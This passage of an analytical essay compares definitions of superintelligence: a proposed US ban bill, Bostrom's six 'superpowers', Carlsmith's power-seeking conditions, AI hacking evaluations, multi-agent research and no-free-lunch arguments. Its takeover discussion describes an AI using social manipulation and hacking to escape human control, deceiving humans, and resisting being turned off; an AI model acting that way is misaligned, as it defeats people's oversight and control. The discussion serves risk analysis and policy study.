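The first of these is a task-based definition with an exceptionally low bar. "Match" means that the system does not have to be better than humans, and "a broad range" could be much less than most. An AI that outperforms humans on nine tasks in ten would certainly qualify, and a critic could argue that ordinary chatbots do too.

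The bill as introduced seems to be stricter about what counts as superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes its task-based test as beating human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. This is still much less demanding than Bostrom's "greatly exceeds" and "virtually all". Because a system has to meet only one of the bill's two tests, the bill would ban a system that was better than people at most things even if it had no prospect of overpowering anyone.

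The bill would also pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had set rules. According to Stan, a summary of the bill defines advanced AI as any system trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. This threshold is much easier to apply, since a developer can estimate the number from its own records, but it doesn't measure what the system can do.

Most of the controversy about the definition concerns a different part of the bill, which would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying AI systems with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get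 around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

Reason objects that this would outlaw AI that already exists. It cites a press release in which the sponsors said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are on the list. Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models had been improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of the use of AI in research. Reason concedes that it is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

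Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. That is compatible with Reason's objection, which concerns the leading AI companies' systems. A better reply is that the list is meant to stop developers before they reach superintelligence, not to define it, so it has to cover some systems that are not superintelligent. Aguilera Briones draws a similar distinction between definitions used to trigger protective action early, for which false alarms can be acceptable, and definitions used to decide whether a particular system has crossed a threshold.

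This is a problem for the bill because its list has to serve both purposes. People could go to prison for up to 20 years for violating the bill's bans, and Reason reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An engineer would want to know in advance whether a coding assistant that makes AI researchers 30% faster "greatly" accelerates their work. Congress could replace "greatly" with a percentage and name a test to measure it, but developers would then have a strong incentive to train systems that score just below the limit.

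## Definitions by tasks that give power

Strategic definitions cover the tasks that would most help someone in a struggle for power, whether or not anyone pays for those tasks. Bostrom's list of six "cognitive superpowers" and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's notion of "advanced capability" are both examples. They pick out the "domains of interest" in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence that matter most to the argument for catastrophe, but they don't replace that definition.

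### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom lists six skills that would be particularly important to an AI trying to take control of the world. The table gives each skill's purpose, as summarised in *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's instalment on the relevant chapter of his book. The last column lists some of the other things an AI would need to benefit from the skill.

| Superpower | What it would help an AI to do | What else the AI would need |
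|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Make itself more intelligent | Computing hardware and time for experiments |
| Strategizing | Achieve distant goals and overcome opposition | Information about its opponents and some means of acting |
| Social manipulation | Escape human control, win support and influence what people do | Contact with people who can help it |
| Hacking | Steal hardware, money and infrastructure, and escape human control | Network access and systems with flaws that nobody has fixed |
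| Technology research | Create military force, surveillance or space transport | Laboratories, materials and factories |
| Economic productivity | Make money to spend on taking over the world | Customers and a way to hold money |

An AI doesn't need to start with all six. If it is very good at AI research, for example, it might be able to build the social skills it lacks.

An AI has one of these superpowers only if its skill substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, which presumably includes everyone else's AI. Suppose two rival companies each build an AI that hacks better than all human hackers put together. If the two AIs are equally good, neither has the hacking superpower. An AI can also lose a superpower without getting any worse, if a competitor's AI catches up.

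### Carlsmith's three conditions

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets a lower threshold, called advanced capability. An AI meets it by outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done at an advanced level, "grant significant power in today's world". Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. The AI can consist of many smaller systems working together, but it should be able to automate the tasks almost fully.

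Carlsmith then adds two separate conditions:

- **Agentic planning:** the AI has objectives, uses a model of how the world works to plan how to achieve them, and then acts on its plans.
- **Strategic awareness:** the model is accurate enough to show what would follow if the AI gained and kept power over people and its surroundings.

AlphaGo meets the first of these conditions but not the second, because it plans its moves but models only the Go board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is not an agentic planner in Carlsmith's sense unless it writes the plan to promote some objective. A strategically aware AI could work out, about as well as a human, what would happen if it got more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use the answers in its plans.

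Carlsmith deliberately leaves all this out of the meaning of "intelligence". He uses "more intelligent than humans" to mean only better at things like planning, learning, communicating and remembering. He says he does not mean something broader, such as skill at achieving objectives, and he invites readers who dislike the word "intelligence" to substitute the list of abilities.

Keeping the conditions separate makes it easier to see what an argument has shown. An AI that designs weapons better than any engineer might have advanced capability but no objectives beyond its current task, in which case the power would go to whoever uses the AI.

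Advanced capability doesn't require superintelligence or even AGI. Read literally, the definition could cover a system that outperforms everyone at hacking but can do little else. Carlsmith says he errs on the side of including weaker systems, some of which might not be very threatening. He doubts that any threshold of capability is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

### Capability and power

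Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects depend on power, the ability to modify one's environment, and that capability alone does not provide this power. An AI may be capable of designing an excellent drug, but people must also run trials, get approval and manufacture the drug before it can cure anyone. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes a long causal chain like this, in which developers turn models into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Adapting can take decades. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous costs of not modernising it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore regard capability thresholds as necessary for large effects but not always sufficient.

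Comparisons between animals also suggest that a large advantage in intelligence doesn't always bring power. Bostrom attributes humanity's dominance to a fairly small improvement in our brains. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, objects that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had no such effect. He asks whether a supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. These comparisons are weaker evidence about an AI with Bostrom's six skills, since neither elephants nor chimpanzees can do research or write software.

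The AI Futures Project replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that enough capability can remove the obstacles to power. For example, an AI company could use superintelligence to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. The group also expects the most aggressive adopters to set the pace, so a hospital's caution matters less than what AI companies, governments and armed forces do.

Strategic definitions partly meet Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because they choose tasks for the power those tasks bring. Such a definition can either name specific tasks or cover whatever tasks do bring power. A tennis coach, for example, could define a "match-winning serve" as one faster than 200 kilometres an hour and measure it with a radar gun, but would then have to show separately that fast serves win matches. If the coach instead defined it as a serve that does win matches, players with such a serve would win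 by definition, but the coach could no longer use a radar gun to tell who has one.

The same choice arises for AI. If advanced capability means superiority at a fixed list of tasks, such as hacking and engineering, experts can test for it, but critics can still deny that it brings much power. If it means superiority at whatever tasks bring power, a system that has it will by definition be powerful or make its owner powerful. But a high test score is then not enough to show that a system has it, so it is harder to show that anyone will build such a system. The second definition in Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill is an extreme case, since it covers AI capable of disempowering humanity. This makes "superintelligence could disempower humanity" true by definition, so the statement is not evidence about what anyone can build.

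Carlsmith's wording leans towards defining tasks by their effects, but he doesn't assume his conclusion. Significant power is much less than control over humanity, and he treats it as a further question whether AI would seek power and whether it would succeed. His probabilities reflect this. In 2021 he thought it about 65% likely that systems meeting all three conditions would be feasible by 2070, but only about 5% likely that they would cause an existential catastrophe by then. (He raised the second figure to more than 10% in 2022.)

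Carlsmith also defines power differently from Narayanan and Kapoor, as roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. A box of matches lets anyone modify a forest enormously but is little help with most other aims, while money and computing hardware are useful for almost anything. His definition therefore better fits arguments about losing control of AI, which depend on what an AI could use against people who try to stop it.

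### Hacking as a test case

The phrase "today's world" is also a problem because a skill brings less power once rivals and defenders have it too. Carlsmith acknowledges that the link between skill and power can shift dramatically as society and technology change. People can also change the rules. In the comments under *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried about an AI that traded well enough to gather trillions of dollars, and another replied that the world would sooner shut down the stock markets and make people buy shares by signing paper forms in person than let that happen.

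An example with invented numbers shows the effect in hacking. Suppose a widely used program has 1,000 serious flaws, and an AI can find 80% of them. If only one attacker has this AI, the attacker can exploit 800 flaws. But if defenders get an equally good AI first and fix the 800 flaws it finds, and the attacker's AI then finds 80% of the remaining 200, the attacker has only 160 to exploit. The AI is just as capable as before, but much less useful to the attacker. However, the attacker can still use all 800 flaws against organisations that haven't installed the fixes.

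Recent tests leave little doubt that AI has become good at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take humans 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version the institute tested the following month succeeded in 6 of 10.

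Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding software flaws from exploiting them. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them measures of exploitation, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Organisations that used the model reported far more flaws than before, but they also spent far more on the search. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited, got only one minor flaw and four false alarms from it. Epoch AI judged the model perhaps comparable to an elite security researcher at finding flaws, which is impressive but does not mean it outperforms the best humans.

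Newer models have gone further. Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers planted no way in. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models broke in without human help on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. But the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result is therefore strong evidence of capability but weaker evidence of power over a well-defended company.

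The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports the AI Security Institute's finding that models anyone can download had reached the hacking ability that leading closed models had four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The institute cautions that this doesn't show whether downloadable models will match the more recent jump by Mythos Preview. Still, a skill that gives great power to its only owner may be widely shared within a year.

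Defenders have the same models, and the AI Security Institute used several to find and fix real problems in a copy of its own research platform. But *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. At the time of the warning, in September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, and nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

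*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks between September and late November. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the agency said that their tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, helped by cheap downloadable models. This is a difficulty for any strategic definition that requires an AI to outperform the best humans. An AI that is mediocre at hacking but tireless and almost free to use can also bring power if enough organisations neglect basic security.

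### Better aim, harder tests

Strategic definitions suit the argument for catastrophe better than economic ones. An AI that outperforms humans at nine in ten paid tasks might be hopeless at hacking, strategy and weapons research. It could then transform the job market without being able to overpower anyone. Another AI might be excellent at those three things but useless at most jobs. An economic definition could rank the first AI above the second, although the second would be a much greater security threat.

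A drawback of these definitions is that strategic skills are hard to measure. Hacking is among the easiest to test, because a model either takes over the network or doesn't. Even so, Irregular's *FrontierCyber* warns that finding a flaw is not the same as achieving an attacker's goal, since the faulty code may never run or the attacker may have no way to reach it. Having models search real software for unknown flaws is more realistic, but once testers disclose a flaw, it is no longer a fair test for the next model.

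Other strategic skills lack even this much evidence. Clients can judge a legal brief within days, but a political strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and nobody can rerun the same war with a different strategist. Bostrom's superpowers are even harder to test because the baseline is the rest of civilisation combined, and no laboratory can recruit every hacker, security team and rival AI in the world for a comparison.

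## Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence by how a mind might outperform ours. The EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*, a wiki entry that cites his book, defines a speed superintelligence as one that has the abilities of a typical human mind but works much faster. The EA Forum defines a collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects that together far outperform "any current cognitive system" in "many very general domains". Its *Quality superintelligence* entry defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". One system could combine all three, such as a thousand fast copies of a mind qualitatively more intelligent than ours.

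### Direct and indirect reach

Each form suits different tasks. A fast mind does well at a long calculation in which every step depends on the one before, and a collective does well at checking a million contracts. A quality superintelligence could solve problems that people couldn't solve however long they tried. Bostrom uses the term "direct reach" for the tasks that a form is especially good at. But he thinks the three forms have the same indirect reach, because each could in time build the others.

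For example, a mind running 1,000 times faster than ours could do a century of AI research in about five weeks, if research needed nothing but thinking. It could use the results to design a better kind of mind and then run many copies of it. A collective could split up the work of designing faster chips, and a quality superintelligence could invent better ways to do both. The phrase "in time" matters a lot, since one form might need a year to build the others and another a century.

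If people can build any of the three forms, humanity has the same indirect reach, so indirect reach can't be what makes a system superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues notice a similar problem with their own definition of ASI, because people could match an ASI at any task by building one and then handing it the task. The researchers therefore compare ASI with groups that have too little time and too outdated technology to build one.

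### Advantages that grow with computing power

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological minds, all of which grow with more or faster computing. Most fit one of Bostrom's forms fairly well, though the list isn't organized that way.

| Advantage | What more computing power adds | Form it mainly helps |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | More text and sensor data per second | Speed |
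| Internal processing speed | Faster steps of thought, or more steps at once | Speed |
| Working memory and memorisation | More material available at once | Perhaps quality |
| Ability to move between computers | Better computers to move to | Speed |
| Exact copying, including memories | More copies running at once | Collective |
| Sharing of experience | More learning passed between copies | Collective |

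Some of these advantages exist even on a slow computer. Anyone can copy a program exactly, for instance, and extra computing power only determines how many copies can run. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold each year. If this continued for a decade, each copy of an AI that can run today could become ten billion copies, more than the human population.

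Genewein and colleagues point out that running more copies of a system doesn't make any single copy more intelligent, although it might make an organisation of them far more capable. Ten billion copies of a mediocre mathematician might still never have a brilliant idea. Of the advantages in the table, only larger working memory might make a mind qualitatively better, and even that is debatable.

### Speed

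The case for speed superintelligence starts from Bostrom's hardware figures, cited in *Superintelligence 5*. Digital components could run ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. A digital mind would not necessarily think faster by the same factors, since it might need many more steps to have the same thought.

Even a very fast mind has to wait for things that don't speed up. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If thinking takes up a fraction *p* of a project and becomes *s* times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, then

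speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, of which 90 are thinking and 10 are experiments and waiting. Then *p* is 0.9. If thinking runs 1,000 times faster, the 90 weeks shrink to about 15 hours, but the other 10 weeks remain. The whole project goes about 9.9 times faster, and even infinitely fast thinking could not speed it up more than 10 times.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Speedup if thinking runs 1,000 times faster |
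|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 9.9 |
| 99% | 91 |
| 99.9% | 500 |

A project therefore benefits from most of the extra speed only if almost all of the work is thinking. This is nearly true of pure mathematics, especially when a computer can check the proof, and of chess analysis, legal research and the search for flaws in a program that the searcher already has. Ordinary programming involves more waiting, because large programs can take hours to test. Drug development is near the other extreme, because faster researchers don't make patients recover or fall ill any sooner. Genewein and colleagues also mention the weather, economies and societies, which nobody can simulate precisely enough to avoid waiting to see what happens. They add that even purely digital AI researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

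However, Amdahl's law assumes that a fast mind would run the project the same way as a slow one. A fast mind could instead use its extra thinking to reduce the time spent waiting for experiments. Suppose it does the equivalent of 1,000 weeks of planning in one calendar week and finds a way to get the same information from 5 weeks of experiments instead of 10. The project then takes 6 weeks, so it finishes nearly 17 times sooner. Simulations and parallel experiments could save more time. But more thinking can't shorten a medical trial that has to follow patients for five years.

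The definition of speed superintelligence is task-based. The tasks are whatever a typical human can do, and the only measure is time. A mind that meets this definition may not be superintelligent in Bostrom's main sense, because with no time limit it might do no better than a typical human. Most real work has a time limit, though, and a mind that gets a thousand years of study in one calendar year could learn many subjects that a typical person never has time for. If an AI beats humans on a test of writing software or finding errors in a contract, speed is one possible explanation.

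### Many minds working together

A human specialist takes years to train, but according to Genewein and colleagues, a company could increase its copies of an AI researcher about twentyfold within hours by reassigning computers from other work. Each copy would start with the same knowledge and could share what it learned with all the others. Because copies could work in parallel, an AI chief executive could talk to every employee, so the company might need fewer layers of management.

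But large groups also have to coordinate. If any two members may need to talk to each other, a group of *n* members has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links. Eight members have 28, while 1,024 have more than half a million. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had between 1 and 32 AI agents build web applications. They counted tokens, the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger groups. This measures resource use, not the quality of the applications.

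Some tasks are also hard to divide. Amdahl's law applies here too, with *p* as the share of the work that a group can divide and *s* as the number of workers. If 90% of a project can be divided, a thousand agents could finish it at most 9.9 times as fast as one agent, even if coordination took no time. Dividing a chain of reasoning can also reduce accuracy. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one model's accuracy on abstract algebra and formal logic fell by about 27% as the number of agents rose from one to eight.

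*Superintelligence 5* suggests that a single mind of comparable speed can do anything a collective can do, and at least as well, because it doesn't need to divide the task or pass messages. A possible exception is a group whose members have different knowledge and approaches. But a fast mind could try different approaches one after another, and copies of a single AI may not differ much, so ten copies that agree may all have made the same mistake. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) therefore proposes a way to estimate how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence.

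### Corporations, markets and science

Corporations, markets and science already combine many human minds, and they do things that no individual could. Nobody could design and build an airliner alone. If such organisations are collective superintelligences, the term loses much of its threat, because people have lived with superintelligences for centuries and mostly kept them under control. (The record is not spotless, since the East India Company came to rule much of India.)

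Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence excludes today's large corporations because a system must vastly outstrip "any current cognitive system", and they are current cognitive systems. But if "current" always means the present day, the definition would eventually exclude every collective superintelligence, since an AI collective built in 2035 would be a current cognitive system in 2036. The definition therefore needs a fixed date, such as 2014, when Bostrom's book came out. A purely human organisation could then qualify one day, for example if the scientific community of 2100 vastly outstrips every cognitive system of 2014.

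The phrase "many very general domains" excludes some organisations for a better reason. Stock markets combine what millions of traders know into prices, but they can't prove theorems or write contracts. Corporations are more flexible because they can hire mathematicians and lawyers, but on a task that can't be divided, a group may do no better than its best member. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. Organisations can also be slow. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a shop owned by the American chain Target. An employee can react at once, but anything Target contributes as an organisation, such as staffing and procedures, took months or years to work out beforehand.

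Science is the hardest case because it covers so many domains. In the comments under *Superintelligence 5*, one reader used four lists of important advances to argue that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The reader concluded that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing, because the scientific community can't absorb what they produce. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One of them, who worked on graphene, said that many people could have done the first experiments, but that a publishable one a few years later was "insanely hard". This second reader also doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s.

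The two explanations have different implications for AI. If the main obstacle is that scientists can't keep up with each other's work, AI systems that share what they learn might largely avoid it. If the remaining problems are simply harder, a collective of AI systems would face the same difficulty.

Genewein and colleagues exclude organisations more directly by making large groups of human experts the baseline for ASI. The EA Forum's definition is also task-based, because it concerns performance across domains. It separately requires that the system consist of many smaller intellects, which is a condition on how the system achieves that performance.

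### Do teams of AI agents beat a single agent?

A team of eight AI agents often uses about eight times as much computing as one agent, so a better result may have little to do with teamwork. Researchers can control for this by giving a single agent as much computing as the whole team.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect teams to do no better. Suppose *C* is everything a single agent can see, *M* is the messages that agents pass to each other based on *C*, and *Y* is the right answer. The messages can leave out information about the answer, but they can't contain more of it than was in *C*. In information theory, this is

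*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. An ideal single agent that uses all of *C* perfectly will therefore do at least as well as the team. Real models don't use long texts perfectly, so a team may win when the material is long or full of distractions. Tran and Kiela tested four models on questions that require combining several facts. With equal amounts of reasoning text, the single agent was best or statistically tied for best, except at a budget too small for useful reasoning.

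Other comparisons mostly agree. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies and found that teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than single agents that could make several attempts or had a matched budget. In one of those studies, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote among five separate answers, with no discussion, 74.7%. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team only tied with a single agent even when the team had two to three times as much computing.

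The type of task matters more than these averages suggest. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 set-ups using matched amounts of computing. Depending on how it was organised, a team of agents could do 80.8% better than one agent at financial analysis, which is easy to divide, or 70% worse at planning in a game where each step depends on earlier ones.

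A team's clearest advantage is that it saves time. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as a chief executive with up to eight specialists. On a test of olympiad-level proofs, the full team scored 39.0% and a single agent 23.8%. When a single agent had to keep working until it had written as much as the team, it scored 38.8%, but it took 132 minutes per problem, compared with the team's 48. On some coding tests, the full team did worse than one agent.

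In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave teams of different numbers of agents the same six hours, rather than the same amount of computing, to recreate large programs from scratch. For the document converter pandoc, one agent's version passed 33.9% of the tests, compared with 50.9% for 128 agents and 55.1% for 1,024. The eightfold increase from 128 to 1,024 agents added only about four percentage points.

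Comparing a collective with a single agent given equal computing is the right way to find out whether teamwork helps, but it can be misleading about what a collective can do in practice. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that settled the problem after roughly 90 years. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the effort took 10,000 agents 88 hours. If they all worked throughout, a single agent of the same speed might eventually have found the proof, but it would have needed about a century to do the same amount of work, which is too long to be practical.

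### Quality

*Superintelligence 5* describes a quality superintelligence as a system that can do intellectual tasks humans can't do in practice, but that need not be better or faster at the tasks they can do. Such a system might not meet Bostrom's main definition, which requires far better performance in virtually all domains. Even AlphaFold might count as a quality superintelligence under this description, since nobody can work out a complicated protein's structure in their head. The definition has to keep requiring generality to exclude it.

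Bostrom explains quality superintelligence by comparing humans with other animals. A chimpanzee would not learn algebra if it had a thousand extra years to live, and neither would a million chimpanzees working together. If a machine were as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees, more time and more people would not let us catch up.

One objection is that much of the human advantage comes from culture. People inherit language, tools and knowledge from earlier generations, so the comparison may show the power of a collective rather than of a better individual mind. Bostrom replies that even isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have impressive skills that no other animal has. This partly answers the objection, but an isolated band also inherits a language and techniques that took many generations to develop.

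The comparison is also hard to reconcile with indirect reach. A million fast chimpanzees could not have built a human mind. If the gap between us and a quality superintelligence is similar, a fast human-like mind might be unable to build one. The best reply is that building a mind doesn't require being able to do what it does. Evolution produced human minds without understanding anything, and the engineers who built AlphaGo could not have beaten it at Go.

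A more basic objection is that the EA Forum's definition is circular. It defines a kind of superintelligence as being "much more intelligent", which is the idea that critics such as Kevin Kelly find unclear. "Better in kind" is no clearer. It isn't a task-based definition, since it mentions no tasks, and it explains little because it leaves open what makes the better mind better.

A defender can fix this by defining quality through tasks. For example, a system could count as better in quality at a task if it succeeds where people would fail even with a hundred times as much time and a hundred times as many people. The numbers are arbitrary, but the test doesn't need a general scale of intelligence. The test is also hard to pass. Mathematicians worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for decades without solving it, but they might have solved it with another century, and the AI system that succeeded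 had thousands of agents. Its proof could therefore be a result of only speed and the number of agents.

The physicist David Deutsch denies that any mind could be better than ours in kind. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that humans are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. He argues partly from the fact that any general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, can run any program that another can. Deutsch thinks that the ability to explain is universal in a similar way, and that humans have it but chimpanzees do not. An AI could then surpass us only in speed and memory, and we could use computers to get more of both.

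The word "practice" in *Superintelligence 5*'s wording provides one answer. Somebody with a pencil and enough paper could carry out any program by hand, but a program with 100 billion steps would take more than 3,000 years at one step per second. People cannot do such a task in any sense that matters to a task-based definition.

The fact about computers probably doesn't support Deutsch's claim about minds either. The same laptop can run a terrible chess program and a brilliant one, so a computer's ability to run any program doesn't make all programs equally good. Similarly, a student may be able to check every line of a proof but not see why the theorem is true, let alone discover the proof. Deutsch could reply that the student would understand it with enough time and interest. That may be true, but it is a claim about human minds that needs its own evidence.

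Even if Deutsch is right, machines could still be superintelligent. His argument would show that quality is a combination of speed and memory, and a machine with vastly more of both could outperform people at nearly everything. People could use computers to narrow the gap, but then the comparison depends on which tools the human baseline includes.

Genewein and colleagues discuss a possible limit on the quality of AI, which they call the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn mostly from human writing, so they may be able to recombine human concepts but not form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's, but with only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton, and doubt that it could reason its way to general relativity. If the barrier is real, AI might surpass us only through speed and memory, and individual systems might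 never get far beyond the human level, though Genewein and colleagues think large groups of them still could.

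## No-free-lunch theorems and measures over all possible tasks

The definitions so far all depend on somebody's choice of tasks, such as paid work or the tasks that bring power. One way to try to avoid this choice is to measure intelligence over every possible task. However, the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of mathematical results, imply that no problem-solving method beats any other when all possible problems count equally. Some critics conclude that general intelligence, superhuman or otherwise, can't exist.

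### What the theorem proves

Suppose an oil company searches for the richest site in a field by drilling one test well at a time, using the results so far to choose where to drill next. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all methods of choosing the next site do equally well on average if every possible pattern of oil is equally likely and no method drills the same site twice. Under these conditions, drilling near the richest wells so far is no better on average than drilling near the poorest, or at random.

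In symbols, let *f* be one possible pattern of values, *m* the number of points a method has looked at, and *d* the list of values it has seen, in order. For any two methods *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>,

Σ<sub>*f*</sub> *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*<sub>1</sub>) = Σ<sub>*f*</sub> *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*<sub>2</sub>),

where *P* is the probability that the method sees exactly the list *d*. The sums cover every possible pattern and count each one equally. If two methods see every list equally often, they must also have the same average on any measure of success that depends only on the list, such as the highest value found.

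A search over three points, A, B and C, shows why. Each point has a value of 0 or 1, so there are eight possible patterns. The aim is to find a 1 in as few looks as possible.

| Values at A, B, C | Looks needed in the order A, B, C | Looks needed in the order C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | Never succeeds | Never succeeds |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
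| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both columns add up to 11, so each order needs about 1.6 looks on average when there is a 1 to find, as does every other order. Letting the first result guide the second look doesn't help either. Of the four patterns with a 0 at A, two have a 1 at B and two have a 1 at C, so seeing a 0 at A gives no reason to prefer either. When all patterns count equally, nobody can learn anything about the values they haven't seen from the ones they have.

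Wolpert and Macready count only the distinct points a search method evaluates, and they explicitly leave out how long the search takes. Their theorem is therefore compatible with speed superintelligence, such as a machine that evaluates the same points as a person but a million times faster.

### Chollet's argument

The AI researcher François Chollet used the theorem in a 2017 essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes the passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Chollet writes that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence" and that the theorem proves it. With its unstated premise added, the argument is:

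1. Averaged over all possible problems, no method of solving problems does better than chance.
2. A general intelligence would have to do better than chance on this average.

Conclusion: General intelligence is impossible, and so is general superintelligence.

Chollet infers that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. In his view, humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses. He compares improving a brain without changing its body and surroundings to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more.

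Premise 1 is a fair summary of the theorem, and the conclusion follows, but premise 2 is flawed. People who call humans generally intelligent don't mean that humans would do well in a universe where the past has no connection with the future. The argument would also show that humans are no more generally intelligent than chimpanzees, since the theorem applies to both, yet only humans have walked on the Moon. Yudkowsky points out that the Moon was a new environment for us but still had a lot in common with Earth, such as the charge of the electron.

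### Why the average is the wrong one

Yudkowsky explains the mistake with coin flips. If every possible sequence of flips is equally likely, then after a thousand heads in a row the chance of another head is still one half. In our world, anyone who saw this would suspect a two-headed coin.

A simple way to learn from such evidence is Laplace's rule of succession. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the probability of heads on the next flip as

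(*M* + 1) ÷ (*M* + *N* + 2).

After four heads and no tails, for instance, Laplace's rule puts the probability of heads at 5/6, whereas a fixed rule might always put it at 73%. If you bet on the side a rule favours, and the coin lands heads 73% of the time, you will soon win about 73% of your bets with either rule. If the coin lands heads only 7% of the time, you will win 7% with the fixed rule and soon about 93% with Laplace's.

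Laplace's rule is therefore more general than the fixed rule, and a human is more general still. If the flips go heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, a human will soon guess what comes next, but Laplace's rule will only learn that about a third of the flips are heads. The more general predictors don't quite dominate the fixed rule, because they do slightly worse in the first few flips of the one coin it fits, but they do much better on other coins.

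The three-point example changes in the same way if some patterns never occur. Suppose the values never decrease from A to B or from B to C, which leaves only 000, 001, 011 and 111. A search that starts at C then finds a 1 on the first look whenever there is one, while a search in the order A, B, C takes two looks on average.

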